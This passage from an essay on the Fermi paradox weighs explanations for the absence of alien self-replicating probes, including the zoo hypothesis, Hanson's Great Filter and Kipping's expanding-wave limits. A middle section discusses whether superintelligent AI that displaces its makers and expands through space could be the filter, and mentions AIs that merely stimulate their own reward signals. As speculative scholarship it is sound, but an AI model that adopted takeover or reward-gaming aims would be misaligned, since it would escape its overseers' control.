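- the number of societies that have ever existed, counting each settled star separately (10⁵ to 10¹⁰)
- the fraction that send out SRPs (at least a tenth)
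- the number of missions each society launches (one to ten)
- the fraction of the Galaxy that each mission reaches (at least a hundredth)

The full range is 100 to 10¹¹ probes "at this very moment". Wiley calls this absurd, and uses it to show how hard the paradox is to escape. However, the calculation never subtracts probes that have broken down, so it estimates how many have arrived rather than how many still work. The lower end isn't cautious either, because it assumes at least 10,000 civilizations, on the grounds that published estimates rarely go lower. That assumption corresponds to a T of a million years or less, which excludes Alone and most of Pompeii from the start.

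Freitas argues that probes could be here and that we have overestimated how easily we would notice them. Wiley thinks this is the best argument that other civilizations could exist in the Galaxy even though we have seen no probes. It might explain how we missed a few probes, but Wiley doubts that it could explain how we missed millions.

The search for probes in the Solar System has been thin. Henrique, Sheikh and Fields (2026), in *Solar System Surface Technosignatures*, write that we have not imaged most surfaces in the Solar System finely enough to rule out artefacts. According to Ellery, only the Earth and the Moon have maps good enough to exclude an object about ten metres across, and then only on the surface. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed the Moon at a resolution of half a metre. A machine-learning program that looks for anything unusual in these pictures picked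 out the Apollo 15 lander, so it can find an artefact. But the trials Ellery describes covered only a few landing and crash sites, and the pictures cannot rule out artefacts in places nobody has checked.

Ellery is also pessimistic about finding traces of SRPs on asteroids. An efficient factory would recycle most of its waste, and the rest would be largely clays and other minerals that also form naturally. Mining scars on a loose pile of rubble would look like collision damage. Discarded machines or pieces of porcelain would be unmistakable, but a factory that repairs and reuses everything would leave few. We couldn't detect fuel mining at Jupiter either, because filling one starship would remove only about a trillionth of the helium-3 in the planet's upper atmosphere.

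The Moon is more promising. It has enough gravity to make industry convenient, and it has thorium, from which a fairly simple nuclear reactor can make its own fuel. Such a reactor uses up thorium-232 and leaves neodymium-144 and barium-137, so Ellery proposes looking for odd ratios of these isotopes. Scientists used similar evidence at Oklo in Gabon, where missing uranium-235 showed that a natural reactor had run 1.8 billion years ago.

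The signal might be very local, though, so someone would have to sample the right place to find it. In Ellery's scenario, 1.5 million factory modules burn almost 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year. The lunar crust holds about ten trillion tonnes, so after a thousand years they would have used less than a millionth of it.

Ellery estimates that small impacts would also destroy or bury anything left on the lunar surface within 40 to 80 million years on average, and within 300 million for some materials. This explains why we might see nothing from a single ancient visit, but it doesn't help much if the galaxy is crowded. At the two-way SETI sample point, about 320 of the visits would have happened in the past 80 million years. If even a few of those visitors had built factories on the Moon, some remains should still be on the surface. Ellery suggests that visitors may also have buried gifts there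 in exchange for the material they took, but this is speculation.

### Are they watching us?

John Ball's zoo hypothesis, proposed in 1973, holds that alien civilizations know about us and deliberately stay hidden. Hart's objection to explanations based on motive applies fully here, since a single message or spacecraft from anyone who disagreed would reveal that they exist.

Barlow replies that we might lie in a zone controlled by just one civilization, so no others would need to agree to leave us alone. This reply works best in the Galactic hegemony region, where the first civilization has a factory at every star before a second appears. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (Forgan 2011) discusses a simple model by Hair in which the first civilization is alone for up to 300 million years, thirty times as long as Barlow's probes need to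 explore the Galaxy. Barlow suspects that people dislike the zoo hypothesis partly because it offends human dignity, which is not evidence against it.

Barlow gives the same reply for multiple zones with agreed borders, but it is much weaker there. A border can stop probes but not radio signals, so every neighbour within range would still have to avoid transmitting.

Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, simulated how easily civilizations might come to share such a rule. The model placed them around a ring of the Galaxy and gave each a date of appearance and a lifetime. A new civilization joined an older one's group if light from the older one could have reached it before it emerged, so that it knew the group's rules from the start. With 500 civilizations, a single group formed only if they lasted more than about 250,000 years on average and appeared close together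 in time. Usually there were several groups, and one ancient, long-lived civilization could not unite them.

This is good evidence against a voluntary zoo in a crowded galaxy. It matters less for Barlow's best case, because 500 civilizations in Forgan's model typically appear no more than a million years apart, while hegemony needs gaps of at least ten million years.

Even a single power would find it hard to maintain one policy across the Galaxy. Orders would be slow to arrive, and Wiley expects societies around different stars to drift apart until they have little in common. Machines that check their instructions for errors and take orders only from home might follow a rule for longer than settlers would, so directed probes would make better zookeepers than most. But they would still have had to leave the Earth alone for as long as their makers controlled the Galaxy.

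The zoo hypothesis is also hard to test, because the zoo's keepers could remove their traces. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, suggests looking for tiny specks of debris, which they might be unable to stop from spreading. Any civilization that works in space produces debris, and starlight pushes the smallest specks into interstellar space. Some of these would drift into the Solar System and settle on the Moon, even if their makers never left their own planetary system. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, argue that searching a cubic metre of lunar soil for such specks could begin to limit estimates of the number of past civilizations in the Galaxy.

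### Or did nobody come?

Barlow favours the remaining answer, that they do not exist, and sees no objection to it "except that it is uninteresting". Astronomers have often guessed that between 1 and 10 per cent of living worlds produce a technological civilization. Many evolutionary biologists put the figure far lower, and Barlow thinks it very possible that intelligence requires several unlikely evolutionary stages. Crawford also narrows the choice to two answers: either other civilizations deliberately leave us alone, as the zoo hypothesis proposes, or there are none. Since many civilizations would be unlikely to all follow the same rules against interfering with us, Crawford concludes that civilizations have probably never been common.

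The case for this answer is good but indirect, because it depends on rejecting the other two. If civilizations are frequent, short lives are a poor explanation unless almost all of them die within a few thousand years. A zoo run by one power remains possible, but there is no positive evidence for it. "They do not exist" refers only to civilizations that launch SRPs, because Barlow counts no others. A galaxy in which thousands of species built radio telescopes but none launched an SRP would still fall in the region called Alone.

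## What does the silence say about the Great Filter and about AI that expands into space?

If nobody else in the Galaxy ever launched an SRP, something stopped them, and it matters to us whether that obstacle lies in our past or our future. The economist Robin Hanson named it the Great Filter. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads among the stars: a suitable star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and a "colonization explosion". Nothing we can see has completed all nine, so at least one step must be far less likely than it looks.

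Biologists have plausible accounts of how life got through the early steps, and technologists have plausible accounts of how we might take the last one. Hanson argues that these accounts can't all be right. The easier it was for life to reach our stage, the harder the remaining step must be. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom hopes that Mars turns out to be sterile. If life began independently on two planets of the same star, its origin can't be the hard part, and the filter is more likely to be ahead of us than behind us. Vertebrate fossils would be much worse news than microbes. But a sterile Mars wouldn't mean we were safe, since there could be one improbable step behind us and another ahead.

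A late filter has to stop nearly every civilization. Bostrom rules out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes because some civilizations would escape them by luck. A collapse that sets a civilization back a thousand years would not be enough either, since some planets are billions of years older than the Earth. The best candidate is a technology that nearly every civilization discovers and that nearly always destroys its discoverers. Hanson puts most of the filter in biology because we understand those steps least, but in the same paper he warns against assuming that whatever we don't understand is extremely improbable.

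### How strong must the filter be?

Barlow's inputs give a rough answer for our Galaxy. They imply about 0.1 suitable planets a year, or a billion over ten billion years. For the Galaxy to fall in the region called Alone, T must exceed 10¹⁰ years. So the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, multiplied by the fraction of living worlds that go on to send out SRPs, must satisfy

$$f_\ell \cdot f_{ci} < \frac{10^{-10}}{0.1} = 10^{-9}.$$

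In this illustration, fewer than one suitable planet in a billion ever produces a civilization that launches probes.

Hanson would call that figure too weak. He argues that even if life arose only once per galaxy, we would still have to explain why nobody has arrived from another galaxy. His tentative account has eleven hard steps, each of which stops 99 candidates in 100 on average. Together they let through one in 10²², and Bostrom estimates that the observable universe has about 10²² stars. The weaker figure is enough to explain the absence of Barlow's probes, which hop 100 light-years at a time and would not leave the Galaxy.

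### What counts as not existing?

Barlow's second fraction, f_ci, covers the steps from the first living cell to the launch of the first probe. It combines the evolution of intelligence, the invention of technology, survival long enough to build SRPs, and the decision to send them.

Suppose two galaxies have a billion suitable planets each. In the first, only one planet produces intelligent beings, and they launch probes. In the second, a million planets produce beings like us, but all except one of these species destroy themselves, dwindle or lose interest before they launch any. Both galaxies have the same T and occupy the same place on Barlow's map, and "They do not exist" is true of the missing civilizations in both. But the filter is early in the first galaxy and late in the second, where a species at our stage has a one-in-a-million chance of launching probes.

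Barlow, who suspects that intelligence rarely evolves, leans towards an early filter. That may well be right, but the case for it has to come from biology, because the silence fits an early filter and a late one equally well.

The biological evidence is hard to interpret because the time a step took on Earth doesn't tell us how hard it was, since we are one of the rare cases where every step succeeded. In Hanson's example, you have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and they would normally take you 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will almost always fail, but when you do succeed, the last two locks take about 14 minutes each on average, although one is ten times harder than the other. The model also predicts that hard steps will be spread fairly evenly through the time available, and Hanson found about five roughly equal gaps between major changes in the fossil record.

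Mills and colleagues challenged this reading in 2025. They proposed a history with no hard steps, in which humans appeared when they did because the Earth's environment opened successive windows of habitability, according to Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*. Hanson had already noticed part of the problem. Large complex cells appear in the record at about the time oxygen built up in the air, so the delay before they evolved may simply be the time the oceans' iron took to rust.

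If Mills and colleagues are right, the even spacing of the steps is no longer good evidence that they were hard. They could still have been hard, since a different explanation of their timing leaves their probability unknown. But if they were easy, either few planets develop the same conditions in time, or more of the filter lies ahead. Ellery notes that criticism of the biological hard steps doesn't apply to future technological hurdles.

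Prokopenko and colleagues argue for an early filter with only two main obstacles, the genetic code and symbolic language. A genetic code is useless without molecules to read it, but the instructions for making those molecules are written in the code, so the two have to arise together. They argue that language posed a similar problem. Their proposal is more specific than a list of nine steps, but they present it as a conjecture and don't estimate how often life gets past the two obstacles.

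Accounting for our ignorance may remove much of the puzzle. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued in 2018 that the biological factors are so uncertain that we could easily be alone. As an invented example, suppose the fraction of suitable planets that launch SRPs could be anything from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁸, with each tenfold range equally likely. The average is about 0.024, which would mean 24 million launches from a billion planets. Yet half of the probability lies below one in a billion, where we should expect none. The silence is astonishing only if we look at the average and ignore the rest of the range. The example works just as well if the low values come from civilizations that die young, so it makes the silence less surprising without showing where the filter is.

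### Could hostile AI be the filter?

Bostrom's list of possible late filters includes superintelligent AI with destructive goals. It differs from nuclear war or a plague because it leaves behind something that could itself travel. Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, builds on a remark by Hanson that the disaster can't be a hostile super-AI "because that should be visible". In terms of probes, the argument has four premises:

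1. An AI that displaced its makers could build SRPs.
2. It would use them to expand.
3. We would notice if it had.
4. We notice nothing.

If all four hold, AI takeover is not a common reason for civilizations to fall silent. The 2014 post *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* extends the point to any AI, friendly or hostile, since either kind could settle the universe. The filter must therefore come before AI. If AI is easy to build, a species at our stage has nearly built it, which leaves little time for a filter still to come. Progress in AI since 2014 makes it difficult to argue that AI is hard to build.

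None of this makes AI takeover unlikely on Earth. Lewis gives the example of a planet with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing intelligent life, which then has only one chance in ten of getting through the arrival of AI safely, and the sky would be just as empty in that case. Lewis still counts the silence as substantial evidence that AI accounts for a smaller share of the danger we face, but this holds only to the extent that one believes in a late filter. If the filter is early, hardly anyone else has ever been able to build AI, so the silence isn't evidence of what happens to those who do.

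### Could the AI die with its makers?

Garrett (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that superintelligent AI arrives before a civilization has a stable presence on more than one planet, and that technical civilizations typically last less than 200 years. Such societies never launch an SRP, so in Barlow's scheme they don't count as civilizations at all, not even short-lived ones.

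Barlow suggested limiting the intelligence of SRPs, and Ellery also wants a probe's AI to be capable but constrained. If such limited machines came first, a civilization could launch probes before it built an AI able to overthrow it. On Earth, AI is far ahead of self-copying machinery, which makes Garrett's order, in which the dangerous AI comes first, more believable.

But Garrett's proposal also requires the AI to fail, because an AI that outlives its makers has millions of years to learn to build a factory on an asteroid. The proposal therefore works as a filter only if the crisis almost always leaves neither people nor machines able to carry on. A war fought with AI weapons might do that once, but it is much harder to believe that it happens 999,999 times in a million.

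Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, denies the first premise in another way. Dougan expects intelligent species to have too few children to replace themselves, and forecasts that humanity will fall to about 10,000 people around the year 3000. Machines would take over more and more of the work, but they would never become conscious and would stop when the last people died.

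Barlow's probes would stop too, but only because their designers chose to give them a stop rule. Copying a factory doesn't require consciousness, and a machine without a stop rule could keep going with no people left on its home planet. The forecast also leaves plenty of time, since about a billion people would still be alive in 2300, when Barlow's technologies might be ready. Hanson's evolutionary reasoning also counts against any filter that depends on small families, because groups that keep having children will make up a growing share of the population.

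### Could it have no reason to expand?

According to Ivliev, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilizations will hand their most complex decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire if the motives for it were prestige and romance. This is more promising than most explanations based on motive, because it requires only that good reasoning lead unconnected species to the same decision, not that they all share a preference for staying home.

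Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. An AI that cares nothing for glory may still want a backup in case of disaster, and launching one takes little energy. A 10-kilogram probe at one per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would supply every star within 100 light-years. Ten kilograms is surely too little for a factory that can copy itself, but a probe a million times heavier would need only about 75 minutes of the 10¹⁶ watts that Ivliev assumes for an advanced civilization.

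An AI might also stay at home because a distant copy could become a rival. Ivliev's calculation, which weighs the value of a backup against the energy it requires, omits this risk. Hanson expects expansion even from a society whose members mostly oppose it, so long as the rest are free to leave, but if an AI had taken over a planet, there might be nobody free to leave.

The argument that one exception is enough then has to apply across civilizations instead of within them. As Bostrom puts it, "It takes but one match to start a fire". If AIs with different goals had taken over a thousand planets, it would be remarkable if none had expanded into space. That might happen if the methods that produce AI tend to produce the same flaw everywhere. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, the 2012 version of Lewis's essay, suggested that AIs might only stimulate their own reward signals and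 so have no use for other stars. Such a flaw would make AI a real late filter if it were nearly universal, but nobody has shown that it is.

### Would we notice?

Ivliev expects machines that have spread through space to be small probes that use few resources, seldom transmit and leave living worlds alone. Astronomers have searched for galaxies that give off waste heat from enormous industry and found no clear case. That search would miss Ivliev's probes, and few people have looked for small probes in the Solar System.

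The third premise is therefore strong for an AI that transforms every planet it reaches, which is the kind Lewis had in mind, and weak for one that leaves a dormant archive on an asteroid. Ivliev's paper, which cites Barlow, concludes that probably no old civilization within reach of us ever acquired self-extending, AI-run industry in space. It does not argue that the Galaxy is full of machines too quiet for us to notice. Ivliev calls Barlow's scheme a possible solution to the Fermi paradox, although the scheme makes the paradox harder. He guesses that we are 50 to 200 years from acquiring such industry ourselves. His conclusion requires only that the filter come before a civilization acquires it, so the filter could be 100 years in our future or four billion years in our past.

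We might also notice nothing because, as Hanson and colleagues argued in 2021, observers like us arise only in places that expanding civilizations have not yet reached. If a wave of machines leaves no observers behind, every young civilization will find its own planetary system untouched.

How well this explains an empty sky depends on how fast the wave travels. Suppose a conspicuous wave sets out from a star 50,000 light-years away. At Barlow's probe speed of 0.01c, its light reaches us almost five million years before the machines do. At 0.999c, the light arrives only about 50 years before them. So selection can explain why we don't see very fast waves, but not why we don't see slow, bright ones. Another commenter on Lewis's essay objected that if fast waves were common, they would have taken most of the available planets long ago, and most civilizations with empty skies would have appeared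 earlier than we did.

### How few launches would fill the universe?

The astronomer David Kipping has worked out how rare such waves must be. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses only three quantities: how often a galaxy launches a wave (λ), how fast the wave travels (u), and the earliest date at which one could start. The method is Barlow's calculation of M on a larger scale, with X as the expected number of waves that have reached a given galaxy and e⁻ˣ as the chance that none has. In a universe that did not expand, and with n_G galaxies in each unit of volume, X after a time t would be about

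$$X \approx \frac{\pi}{3}\, n_G\, \lambda\, u^3\, t^4.$$

Kipping's full version accounts for the expansion of the universe, which slows the waves' progress. These waves never end, unlike Barlow's civilizations, so the model has no lifetime L.

Waves travelling at 0.1c would fill half the universe by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever launched one, assuming launches could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If they could start only after 7.3 billion years, the figure is one in 240,000. With the earlier start and waves close to the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. Ten times as many launches would fill 99.9 per cent of the universe. As an illustration, the same formula applied to Barlow's 0.01c gives about one galaxy in a thousand to fill half.

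These results quantify Hanson's complaint about "once per galaxy". If each galaxy has a billion suitable planets, one launch per million galaxies is one per 10¹⁵ planets, a million times rarer than the limit from Barlow's inputs.

But Kipping's limit applies to machines that, in the model, spread in a wave and leave each galaxy they reach unable to produce observers. Barlow's probes would await instructions wherever they found complex life, so we could still have evolved if probes like these had come here a billion years ago. Our existence is therefore evidence only about the machines in Kipping's model. The evidence against probes like Barlow's is that nobody has found one, and its strength depends on how thoroughly people have searched.

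Even for the first kind, Kipping is cautious about what our existence proves. Under one common rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Every observer lives in an untouched region, even if only a tiny part of the universe remains untouched, so under this rule our being in one is almost no evidence of how full the universe is.

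The rival Self-Indication Assumption gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. There are few observers if launches are rare because civilizations are rare, or if launches are so common that the waves leave little room for them. Kipping finds that the number of observers is greatest when the waves fill about 63 per cent of the universe. Under this rule, waves that destroy habitable worlds would not be surprising. Kipping sees the silence as tacit support for such waves, but grants that something else might be keeping the number of observers down. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right.

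The 63 per cent also depends on Kipping's assumption that the number of launches is proportional to the number of civilizations, so that a fixed share of them launch. If that share can vary, the Self-Indication Assumption favours a universe with a late filter, where civilizations are common but almost none of them launch anything, because that universe has the most observers.
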